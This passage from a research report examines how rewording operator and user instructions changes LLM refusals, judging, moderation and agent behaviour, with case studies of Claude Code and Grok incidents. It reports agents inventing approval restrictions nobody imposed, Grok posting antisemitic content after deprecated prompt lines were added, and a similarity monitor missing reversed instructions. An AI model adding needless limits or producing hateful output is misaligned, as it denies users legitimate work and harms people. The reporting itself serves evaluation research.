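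Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused exactly as often under the fourth framing as under the baseline. Because the framings are not paraphrases, the equal rates are not a clear sign of stability. Sonnet may have ignored the new instruction, or it may already have been refusing whenever it was in doubt. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which.

Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by only 5.6 points, which *RefusalBench* attributes to a filter outside the model. If a filter blocks a request before the model can answer, instructions to the model make little difference. The counts fit this explanation. Opus refused 175 times under the baseline and 170, 175, 180 and 180 times under the alternatives, all multiples of five, as they would be if the filter treated a prompt the same way in all five runs. The few prompts that Opus answered were all benign.

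The filter that Jordan found in front of the newer Claude Opus 5 blocked 794 prompts, 517 of which came from collections labeled as benign.

Opus's refusal rate also started so close to 100% that it could rise by at most 2.8 points. This ceiling effect would hide any tendency to refuse more under a more cautious prompt. A fairer test would use questions that Opus refuses about half the time and count the filter's blocks separately.

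The judging is also uncertain, because *RefusalBench* counts both direct and indirect refusals and its judges failed on some answers. Refusal counts across framings differ by at most 10 answers out of 180 for Opus and 12 for Sonnet, so a few wrong verdicts could noticeably change either range, but they could not account for Nova's 156 refusals.

### Vague permissions and missing requests

Two studies from November 2026 show that a small edit can easily change what a model has reason to do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* examined agents that summarize their work so they can continue a long task without the full history. Some summaries contained restrictions that nobody had imposed, such as requiring approval for an action that was already allowed.

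When the researchers replaced a vague sentence about approval with an exact one, the rate of invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8%. On fresh cases, the same change lowered it from 1.8% to 0.3%. To give a hypothetical example, an operator could replace "Some changes need approval", which leaves an agent to guess which ones, with "Deleting a customer record needs approval, and nothing else does."

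In one set of replays, agents with an invented restriction in their summary asked for confirmation in 247 runs. In 203 of those runs, they asked about the exact action and target they were allowed to handle. When the researchers replaced the restriction with neutral text, such requests became less common in 38 of 63 cases and more common in one.

A vague instruction and an exact one are not equivalent, even if their writers had the same rule in mind. If an agent guesses wrongly what the vague one means, the wording contributed to the mistake. The operator can fix the problem by writing a clearer sentence, without changing the model.

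The second study, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), reworded users' messages. It tested how eight models respond when a user pushes back on an answer, for instance by appealing to authority or to other people's opinions. The researchers wrote five versions of each kind of pushback, intending to change the wording but not the pressure. Graders classed 0.9% of responses as abandoning the answer under the original version, and 25% to 30% under three of the other versions.

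Those three versions dropped an explicit request to reconsider or double-check. Without it, models often responded to the remark itself. For example, when a user said that the model's friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends. The graders counted such replies as the model abandoning its answer, although it had not withdrawn it.

The researchers then had the answers marked as abandoned regraded to separate real withdrawals from objections to the user's premise. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of these answers turned out to be objections. In some models, therefore, most of the apparent wording effect came from a missing request and a grading category that was too broad. They kept the flawed versions because they had committed to them in advance, and rewriting them after seeing the results could have biased the study.

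### How researchers check equivalence

The quickest check of whether a rewording keeps the meaning is a similarity score, like the one ParaGuard used for its variants of harmless prompts. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a similarity check in a working agent system. The check was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, but it missed all 56 meaning-changing rewrites that Frias gave it. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96, and the alarm was set to go off below 0.60.

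Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, so a reversal can look more similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase that replaces nearly every word. Changes from "must" to "should" were among the hardest for the safeguard to detect. No threshold, however strict, would have separated the harmful rewrites from the faithful ones, because the harmful ones scored between 0.83 and 0.9997 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. The test was small and covered one deployed system. Two of the other similarity models Frias tried could distinguish reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same amount of vocabulary with the original.

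Researchers still commonly use high similarity scores as evidence that a paraphrase preserves meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which reworded the instructions given to LLM judges, reports an average similarity of 0.93 and notes that this exceeds a common threshold of 0.80. Frias's reversed drug instruction scored higher than both. The two studies used different similarity models, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but neither 0.80 nor 0.93 is enough to establish equivalence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* sensibly added ratings from three models and three people.

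Another kind of program estimates whether one sentence follows from another. If each follows from the other, they should mean the same. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) compared this two-way test with other methods on 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, most of which clearly changed the law, such as replacing the French for "must" with the French for "may". Baral measured how far each method's score fell after the edit, where a drop of 0 means the method treated the two sentences as identical and a drop of 1 means it treated them as unrelated. Scores fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for similarity methods, 0.37 for an LLM judge and 0.67 for the two-way test.

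That makes the two-way test look best, but Baral did not include harmless paraphrases, so the test may reject many of those too. In Frias's study, a method of the same type did little better than chance on rewrites from a separate source.

LLM judges can consider the context and explain their verdicts, but Baral's judge was too lenient. It gave the altered clauses an average of 6.7 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. The average was 4.7 when "must" became "may" and 8.0 when "may" became "must", though the second change can be just as serious for an operator, since a help desk that *must* offer a discount will cost more to run than one that *may*. Part of the leniency came from a scoring guide that took off one point per error. With a simpler instruction, the judge's own score on Baral's scale rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

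*When Protection Overrides Consequences* required two judges to agree on its rewritten dilemmas, but this helps only if the judges don't tend to miss the same errors.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Baral reanalyzed ratings from five law students who had judged whether simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Three of them averaged 7.6 out of 10, and the other two averaged 4.3. On 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, people rated the equivalence of reworded prompts at 76 out of 100 on average, which could hide a few pairs with real differences. Reviewers also usually compare the sentences alone, without the user requests that would expose a difference.

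A more systematic approach is to control what kind of change a paraphrase makes, so that if a model's behavior changes, researchers know which kind of edit preceded it. *Say It Another Way* (2025) introduced AUGMENT, which generates specified types of paraphrase and then filters them. The filters check that each paraphrase follows the instructions for its type, keeps the original meaning and resembles something a real user might write. The last requirement would also help to exclude strange sentences such as "Use no word count except N." The paper demonstrated AUGMENT on question-answering datasets, so a version for system prompts would need examples of how operators write.

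A paraphrase can belong to a recognized type and still change an instruction. *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (Wahle, Gipp and Ruas, 2023) uses a collection that distinguishes 26 types, including changes of modal verb (such as "must" or "should") and additions or deletions. Additions or deletions account for 4,733 of the collection's 16,813 labeled examples. Dropping a few words may matter little in a general collection of paraphrases, but in an instruction those words may be the exception or, as in the pushback study, the request itself. AUGMENT's meaning filter is supposed to catch such cases, so the method still depends on that filter being reliable.

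When researchers can't tell whether a wording is equivalent, they can report results with and without it. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis of recommendations using only the three phrasings that models never refused, and their main conclusions held. In *RefusalBench*, leaving out the "if in doubt" framing reduces Nova Pro's range from 86.7 points to 0.6 and DeepSeek R1's from 31.1 to 15.0, while Opus 4.7's stays at 5.6.

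## Tests that found little effect, and errors in scoring

Scoring errors can also make wording appear to matter more than it does. If a scoring program accepts a correct answer in one form but marks it wrong in another, any rewording that changes the answer's form will look like a loss of ability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from such scoring errors.

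### How a scoring program can create a wording effect

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. A template is the fixed text around a question, so they reworded task instructions, not an operator's system prompt. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, one template imitates a game show and another imitates a message from a galactic archive, but all 12 ask for a short answer.

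The usual score for NarrativeQA measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the answer gets 0.5 out of 1. A template that leads a model to spell out numbers will therefore make the model seem worse at reading stories.

Multiple-choice tests often use log-likelihood scoring. The scoring program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. In an invented example, the right answer is C. One template ends with "Response:", so the model is about to write a letter, and C gets 90% of the probability. Another template asks for the form "I have chosen option C", so the model is about to write "I", and the four letters share perhaps a thousandth of the probability. Which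 letter is most probable then has little to do with the question. If it happens to be A, the program marks the model wrong, even though the model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option C".

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under this kind of scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Guessing would achieve about 25%, so the score under the worst template was almost useless as a measure of the model's knowledge.

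Hua and colleagues then had the models write their answers and gave each answer to an LLM judge, along with the question and the correct answer. Gemma 2's standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, to check whether the effect was small only because recent models are better. For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored the answers. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, so the stricter method had been rejecting many correct answers. Sclar and colleagues found their 76-point gap on a larger Llama 2 model. Hua and colleagues did not rescore that experiment, which used different tasks and included solved examples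 in its prompts, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain.

An ordinary program can also serve as the scorer, provided it accepts every correct form of an answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the language-model judge's.

### Where better scoring does not settle the matter

Hua and colleagues' results are strong evidence that rewording a question rarely changes how much a model knows. They are weaker evidence about products, because some of what counts as a scoring error in a benchmark is a real failure in a product whose code checks the format. Judge errors can't explain the large gaps on the marker rule for coding agents, because scoring only required checking whether the comment was in the file.

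The judge can also add variation to the scores. Hua and colleagues scored the ARC-Challenge answers with two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For six of the seven models, the spread across templates was about the same with both. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most of its apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from the scoring.

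### Two tests of what models choose to do

Some behaviors other than accuracy have also held steady under rewording. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in charge of businesses and made them choose between meeting a target and avoiding harm. In one scenario, the model manages a farm, and the option that raises the harvest also injures some workers. The system prompt, where an operator's instructions would go, contained the goal and the scenario, and the user's message contained the two options.

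Qwen3 8B chose the harmless option 7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 96% of the time. Simhi and colleagues also ran the benchmark with paraphrased prompts and report consistent results. Adding text that stressed the importance of the goal did lower some models' safety scores by ten points or more, but that text puts more pressure on the model, so it is not an equivalent rewording.

The scoring program only had to find the letter after the words "My answer is". Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit on its reasoning often failed to use this form, and Simhi and colleagues warn that its results should be treated with caution. It scored 34% on avoiding harm to people, compared with 56% without the limit. Some of that difference may come from answers that the program couldn't read and counted as wrong.

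*When Protection Overrides Consequences* describes its test with reworded dilemmas in more detail. Only the user's question changed, while the system prompt was always "Answer the user's question". In one dilemma, a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolor are out in the rain, and the model must say which it would bring under cover first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote all 285 dilemmas. Two other models then checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and actually changed the wording. If either model objected on any point, the researchers dropped the rewrite, which left 262.

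Four models answered each version four times. The table shows how often they put the person or animal first, with a 95% interval for the change.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

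All four intervals include zero. For the first three models, the test makes an average shift of ten points or more unlikely, but for Jev, a system that picks between options instead of writing text, the result is compatible with a fall of 22 points. The intervals are wide partly because the dilemmas come from only 34 basic situations, so many dilemmas differ only in details such as the breed of dog.

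Another experiment in the same paper found a slightly larger effect of paraphrasing. The researchers edited a model's own earlier statements about which side faced more risk and then asked it to choose. For the model dots3-note-prev, removing the risk judgment lowered the share of choices favoring the side at greater risk by 15.6 percentage points, and paraphrasing the judgment lowered it by 5.7. Text that a model wrote itself is very different from an operator's instruction, but changing only the wording produced more than a third of the apparent effect of the content.

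### The same average with different answers

Individual answers can change even when the average barely does, as the refusal tests by Zhou and colleagues showed. GLM's results are another example. For 105 of the 262 original dilemmas, GLM put the person or animal first in at least one of four answers. The count was also 105 for the reworded dilemmas.

The 105 dilemmas can't all have been the same ones both times, so some dilemmas must have changed in each direction. The 95% interval for the change runs from −8.6 to +8.6 points. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the situations and comparing each dilemma with its own rewording. If the same 105 had come up both times, every comparison would have been zero and the interval would have had no width.

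Rewording may not have caused these changes. On about 38% of the original dilemmas, GLM chose each of the two options at least once in four runs of the same text, so a second set of runs would have produced a different list even without rewording.

Such changes matter most when each answer affects a different person, as in content moderation. Companies used to train a model on thousands of examples that people had labeled, but many now put the written policy in a prompt. That policy is a standing instruction from the operator, so experiments that reword it are closer to this report's subject than most.

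Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, worked with moderators at a music platform and had GPT-4o-mini decide whether users' playlist requests broke the rules and, if so, in which category, such as hate or self-harm. They rewrote the policy in several styles that kept nearly the same information. The model was most accurate with a version that used headings and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

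Two versions of the prompt, one with only the punctuation changed and the other with tighter phrasing, had nearly identical average accuracies over five runs (78.90% and 78.97%). Palla and colleagues found that the two prompts still led to different decisions on the same requests.

The average error rates don't show how often the two versions of the policy led to different decisions. One version got 21.10% of requests wrong and the other 21.03%. If the errors fell on nearly the same requests, the versions could differ on as few as 0.07% of cases. If they fell on entirely different requests, the versions would differ on about 42%. A team that compared only the averages would approve the edit in either case, but in the second, about two in five users would get a different decision because of it.

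The software allowed the model to output only the listed categories, so unreadable answers can't be the cause. Some of the conflicts could still be noise, since the model's decisions may also vary between runs of the same version.

The human checks by Hua and colleagues show the same pattern with much less noise, because their models always picked the most likely next word. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers to 73% of the questions were all right or all wrong, while the other 27% varied with the template. The share that varied was 14% for ARC-Challenge and 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

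These figures cover 12 templates, so they overstate the effect of a single edit. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, switching between two templates would change whether the model answers correctly on an estimated 4% of questions, but would typically change its average accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The model's accuracy is about 90%, so if its results under two templates were unrelated, they would differ on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of questions. Hua and colleagues report an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The actual disagreement is therefore about 23% of that 18%, or roughly 4% of questions.

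Whether 4% is a lot depends on the product. It hardly matters to a company that wants a tutor to be right 90% of the time, but a company that has to explain each decision to the person affected can't rely on a stable average.

### Stable decisions under longer policies

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, report that individual decisions were far more stable. They gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky at four levels of detail, from 242 words of label descriptions to a full text of about 3,000 words with reasons and detailed rules. Gemma 4 made the same flagging decision at all four levels for 95% of 1,000 random posts, and Qwen 3.5 did so for 96%.

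The longer versions contain rules and exceptions that the shorter ones lack, so this is not a test of paraphrase. A model that follows the policy should change some of its decisions. Arguably, this makes the result more reassuring, because a light rewording should affect a model's decisions less than 2,800 words of new material would.

But most of the posts were easy to judge. The researchers' own review found only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so a model that flagged nothing under every version of the policy would have scored 100% for stability. Gemma 4 changed 5% of its decisions, nearly twice the share of posts that were unsafe. Those changes roughly halved its rate of flagging from the shortest policy to the more detailed ones. A fairer measure of stability would count only posts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a policy's wording is more likely to affect the decision.

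### Judges are sensitive to wording too

LLM judges can replace rigid scoring, but their verdicts can also change when their instructions are reworded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five judge models at a temperature near zero, each with an original prompt and four rewordings, on tasks such as rating how correct an answer is or saying whether a reply is understandable. When the same prompt was run five times, the judges' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement fell to an average of 0.40 in the study's breakdown by task and 0.24 in its headline figure. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

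Some of this drop probably occurs because the prompts differ in meaning. One asks whether a reply is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and a reply can be understandable without being easy. Kappa also treats a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so it overstates small differences. But agreement was also low on yes-or-no questions, where this problem doesn't arise.

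A model used as a judge can be about as inconsistent across repeated runs of one unchanged prompt as it is across reworded prompts. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, the repeated runs agreed with a kappa of only 0.39.

Again, most of this did not show up in the averages. On three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. Messing found that the wording of judges' instructions explained under 0.5% of the variance in a benchmark's average score. This is compatible with the low agreement on individual answers, because such disagreements may not show up in an average.

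When judges rated everyday conversations, no pair of models changed places in the rankings between wordings. When they rated the correctness of answers to factual questions, models' positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third.

The instability of judges is a problem for studies of behavior, but it weakens the argument of Hua and colleagues less than it might seem. They used the same judge instructions for all 12 templates, so a badly worded judge prompt would tend to raise or lower all 12 scores together. Random mistakes would increase the spread of the scores. A judge that accepted nearly everything could hide real differences, but the students' grades mostly rule that out, since they agreed with the judge's verdicts at a kappa of 0.92 overall. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where answers are free text and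 the students also disagreed more among themselves.

Their judge also had a correct answer to compare with, but a judge that scores warmth or sycophancy does not, so its scores depend more on how its instructions describe that quality. For those behaviors, replacing a rigid program with a judge may remove one source of error but add another.

Averaging a judge's scores over several wordings of its prompt seems to help. On the three datasets with human ratings, the average score from five wordings correlated with people's scores at 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompt alone. The researchers point out that the gain may come partly from asking five times, whatever the wording.

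### How people respond to reworded instructions

People, the usual alternative to a model for tasks such as moderation, are not perfectly consistent either. Earlier research cited in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that paraphrasing the guidelines for human annotators lowered their agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same changes to the instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Ten people answered each item under each version, and each model answered 100 times. The researchers then measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the one under the original instructions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match.

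The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is noise from having only ten answers per item, so the gap is not good evidence that people are more sensitive. A trivial change to one conjunction in the list of labels produced a distance of 0.31 or 0.32 for people, even though it had no statistically significant effect on them. The models' distances varied much more from one change to another, from 0.02 for that conjunction to 0.57 for a new set of labels. The top of that range is not a wording effect, because new labels require different answers.

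Changes that kept the task the same also affected people. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels significantly changed people's ratings and moved the models' answers by 0.18 to 0.48. In the emotion task, adding "Be careful with your answer" significantly changed people's answers but moved the models' answers by less than 0.1. Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than models with typing errors and reordered labels, but one set of misspelled labels also significantly changed people's answers.

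It is unclear from the comparison how much steadier people are than the models, because noise in the human answers makes it hard to see differences between one change and another. Drawing ten answers from each model instead of 100 would make the human and model results comparable.

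## Two production incidents: Claude Code in 2026 and Grok in 2025

Anthropic added new instructions to its coding agent and removed them four days later. xAI's chatbot Grok received old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Both companies operated their own products, so these were operator instructions. Neither incident tested a paraphrase, so the changes in behavior are not wording effects. They do show how hard it is to predict what a line of text will do in a product, even for the company that trained the model.

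### Claude Code in March and April 2026

After weeks of complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three separate changes.

One change was to reasoning effort, a fixed setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the interface could look frozen while the model was thinking. It restored the old default on April 7.

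Anthropic also added two length limits to the system prompt on April 16, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.7. The agent was to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) and at most 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

The third was a caching bug in ordinary software. From March 26 to April 10, it kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The lower effort default was also in force for 12 of those days, so complaints from that period are hard to assign to one cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files, in which Stella Laurenzo found Claude doing less research before it edited code. Either the lower effort or the lost reasoning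 could produce that pattern. The length limits took effect six days after the bug fix, so they didn't overlap with either of the other faults.

### What Anthropic knew and what its tests missed

Anthropic knew roughly what it was giving up when it lowered the effort setting, because the setting trades reasoning for speed. It misjudged how much users would mind, and later called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". Users could see the setting and change it back, and Anthropic made it more prominent, but InfoQ reports that most stayed on medium.

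Weeks of internal testing showed no regression from the length limits, which were meant to make the agent less wordy and didn't mention code. Anthropic found a problem only during the investigation, when it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed that the limits had lowered quality by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One plausible reason is that an agent rereads its own notes as it works, so limiting their length may also cut out some planning and checking.

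A drop of that size is easy to miss. If an agent solves 80% of tasks without a new line and 77% with it, the difference measured over 200 independent runs per version has a standard error of about 4.1 points, which is more than the drop. The drop reaches two standard errors at about 1,500 runs per version, and a test needs about 2,900 per version to detect it four times out of five. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, but more runs don't help if the tests leave out the kind of task that got worse results. InfoQ blames the narrow test suite and adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public ones.

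Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Because each change affected a different group of users at a different time, the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

The lower effort default lasted 34 days and the length limits lasted four. Anthropic had chosen the default deliberately and had to change its mind about it, whereas the length limits caused a measured loss of quality, which left little to debate once somebody had found it. The difference in duration therefore doesn't show that text is easier to fix than a setting. Users could reverse the effort change themselves from the first day. They had no setting to remove the length limits, and most would not have known the limits existed,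 because Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt.

One Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treats the success of that user's workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five failures at once, and one user's impression that it helped can't show which of them mattered.

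According to InfoQ, Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes the system prompt, release changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public build.

### What removing a line can show

Researchers call this kind of test an ablation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else held fixed. The result shows what the component contributes when all the others are present, which may differ from what it contributes alone.

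This matters for the length limits, because Anthropic states that they hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". In an invented example, an agent solves 80% of tasks with neither of two lines about brevity, 80% with either one alone, and 77% with both. Removing either line restores all three points, so each appears to be responsible for the whole loss. If either line alone were instead enough to lower the rate to 77%, removing only one would change nothing, and both would appear harmless.

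To catch the second case, a tester has to remove lines in pairs. A 40-line prompt has 40 lines to remove singly but 780 pairs, and few companies would test every pair if each test took a couple of thousand runs.

The same text can also help one model and harm another. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested instruction files for web development by removing one part at a time: the positive rules, the prohibitions or the example code. The examples helped the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and GPT-5.1 slightly, but hurt Claude Sonnet, so their average effect was close to zero. With Sonnet excluded, the average was a gain of 4.2 percentage points. Removing the prohibitions changed the outcome in 185 cases, 111 in one direction and 74 in the other, so an instruction's average effect can hide a good deal of harm on particular tasks.

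That experiment included only the model-project pairs where the whole file had helped, by 5.1 points on average. Across the full study, the files did slightly more harm than good, so the figures for each part don't apply to instruction files in general.

An ablation compares the same prompt with and without a given line. It can show that a 100-word limit lowers quality, but not whether "Keep final responses brief" would have done less damage. Anthropic would have had to test alternative wordings to find that out.

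### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and called itself MechaHitler. Most of what follows relies on the explanation xAI published four days later.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 changed code upstream of the chatbot and unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled Grok on X.

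xAI then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible, in the words of the statement that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. It identified three. The first told Grok that it tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third asked it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

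None of these lines is an instruction to produce hateful content, and the third would look normal in almost any chatbot's prompt. But xAI said they led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances in order to be engaging, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. The company singled out the instruction about tone and context. An agent that reflects the tone of a post will be friendly in a thread about recipes, but in a thread full of abuse, following the same instruction means being abusive, and the instruction then competes with whatever else the model has learned about how to behave. The Brussels Times' *Elon Musk's AI company apologises for 'Hitler' messages sent by Grok model* adds that Grok sometimes tried to validate users' views. Someone who tested the three lines on ordinary posts would probably have found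 nothing wrong.

This is the company's own account of its failure. The company identified the lines but didn't report how often Grok misbehaved with and without each one, so outsiders can't check the result or tell whether the lines caused the misbehavior separately or together.

According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, another suspected cause was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added to Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend. People who compared versions of the prompt noticed that xAI deleted this line after the incident. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, doubted that the line was the cause. He argued in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. He said this before xAI named the three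 older lines, so he wasn't disputing xAI's account, but his argument would apply to those lines too.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, partly supported this view. On the day of the explanation, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative quotes him. The two accounts are compatible if training made the behavior possible and the three lines triggered it. If so, the same lines might have been fairly harmless when given to a different model.

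xAI changed several things at once, so the end of the incident doesn't settle the question. It removed the old code, reworked the rest of the system and announced that it would block hate speech before Grok could post it. According to The Decoder, the revised prompts still encouraged politically incorrect statements backed by empirical evidence. This is weak evidence that such a line alone was not enough to cause the behavior.

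xAI kept editing Grok's public prompt after that, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) traces the changes over a week. On July 15, xAI deleted a line about Grok's dry sense of humor and added one requiring Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Grok's failure was much easier to notice than Claude Code's, since anyone on X could read the posts, while nobody could see a 3% drop in coding quality from a single session. Anthropic wrote its length limits on purpose and tested them, but nobody at xAI seems to have meant to use the three lines in July, so a careful review of the intended prompt would have missed them. A program that compares the text the model receives with the text the company approved might have caught them before the first reply.

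### Rewriting guidance for a new model

Operators also rewrite instructions when nothing has gone wrong, often because they have changed models. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can compare two versions of the same guidance. *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains the Fable 5 prompt dated June 9, and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the Fable 5.1 prompt dated September 1. (These are Russian and German pages of Anthropic's documentation, but the prompts are in English.) Both prompts have a passage about lists and bullet points.

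| Subject | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| When to use lists | Only if the user asks or they are essential for clarity | If the user asks or they help with clarity |
| Reports and technical explanations | Prose, unless the user asks for a list or ranking | No separate rule |
| Length of each bullet | At least one or two sentences | No rule |
| User asks for minimal formatting | No separate rule | Always comply |
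| Friendly or emotional chats | Prose in typical conversation | No formatting, because it seems formal |
| Declining a task | No bullets | No bullets, in the same words |

Both passages call for the minimum formatting needed for clarity, but they are not equivalent. If someone asks for an explanation of how to set up a database, the Fable 5 prompt requires prose, while the Fable 5.1 prompt allows a numbered list if it helps.

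The new text is also a little less clear, because if a list helps with clarity but isn't needed for it, one sentence permits the list and the next discourages it.

A remark about length comes closest to an equivalent rewording. The old passage allows short casual responses and adds that a few sentences is fine. The new prompt has almost the same remark in a different place. But the new prompt also adds an instruction to be brief and to give only a high-level summary unless the user wants more, so shorter answers from Fable 5.1 would not show that the remark works better in its new position.

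Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, argues that the old guidance was partly to blame for Fable 5's tendency to squeeze short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. Breunig says the old prompt discouraged bullets without explaining why, and considers the new version better because it gives a reason. The article links to a leaked copy of the prompt, but its formatting passage matches the published one. Breunig's account of the style is plausible, since a model that can't use bullets may still organize its answer as a list. It is untested, though, because the model and the prompt changed together. Separating their effects would require running each model with each version of the passage.

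Even the published prompts are incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, and its answer included rules that are not in the published text. According to the model, the app adds more instructions depending on which features are on. Some of these could affect formatting.

In July 2026, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). One old rule told the agent to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. The replacement tells it to match the surrounding code, including how heavily that code is commented. In a file full of long comments, the agent should now write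 long comments too, which the old rule prohibited.

"No measurable loss" deserves some caution, because the length limits also passed their tests in April. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be sure that an edit to the system prompt improved the product. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team replied, "We don't have complete confidence." The team starts with evaluations of coding ability and adds tests for behavior that annoys users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. It also keeps a separate system prompt for each model, and older models still get the long one.

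Wu gave an example of a rule the team had softened. The agent used to have to verify every front-end change to a website, which made little sense when a user only wanted a few words replaced. The rule is now to run the app after larger changes to the user experience. Wu wasn't satisfied with that either, because the model has to decide what counts as a large change.

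## What testing can establish for free text and for fixed settings

Assurance is justified confidence, from tests or argument, that a deployed system will behave within stated limits. Nobody can test a chatbot in every conversation it will have, so assurance requires generalizing from tested cases to untested ones. Wording effects make it harder to generalize from one instruction to others with the same meaning.

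### The argument for fixed settings

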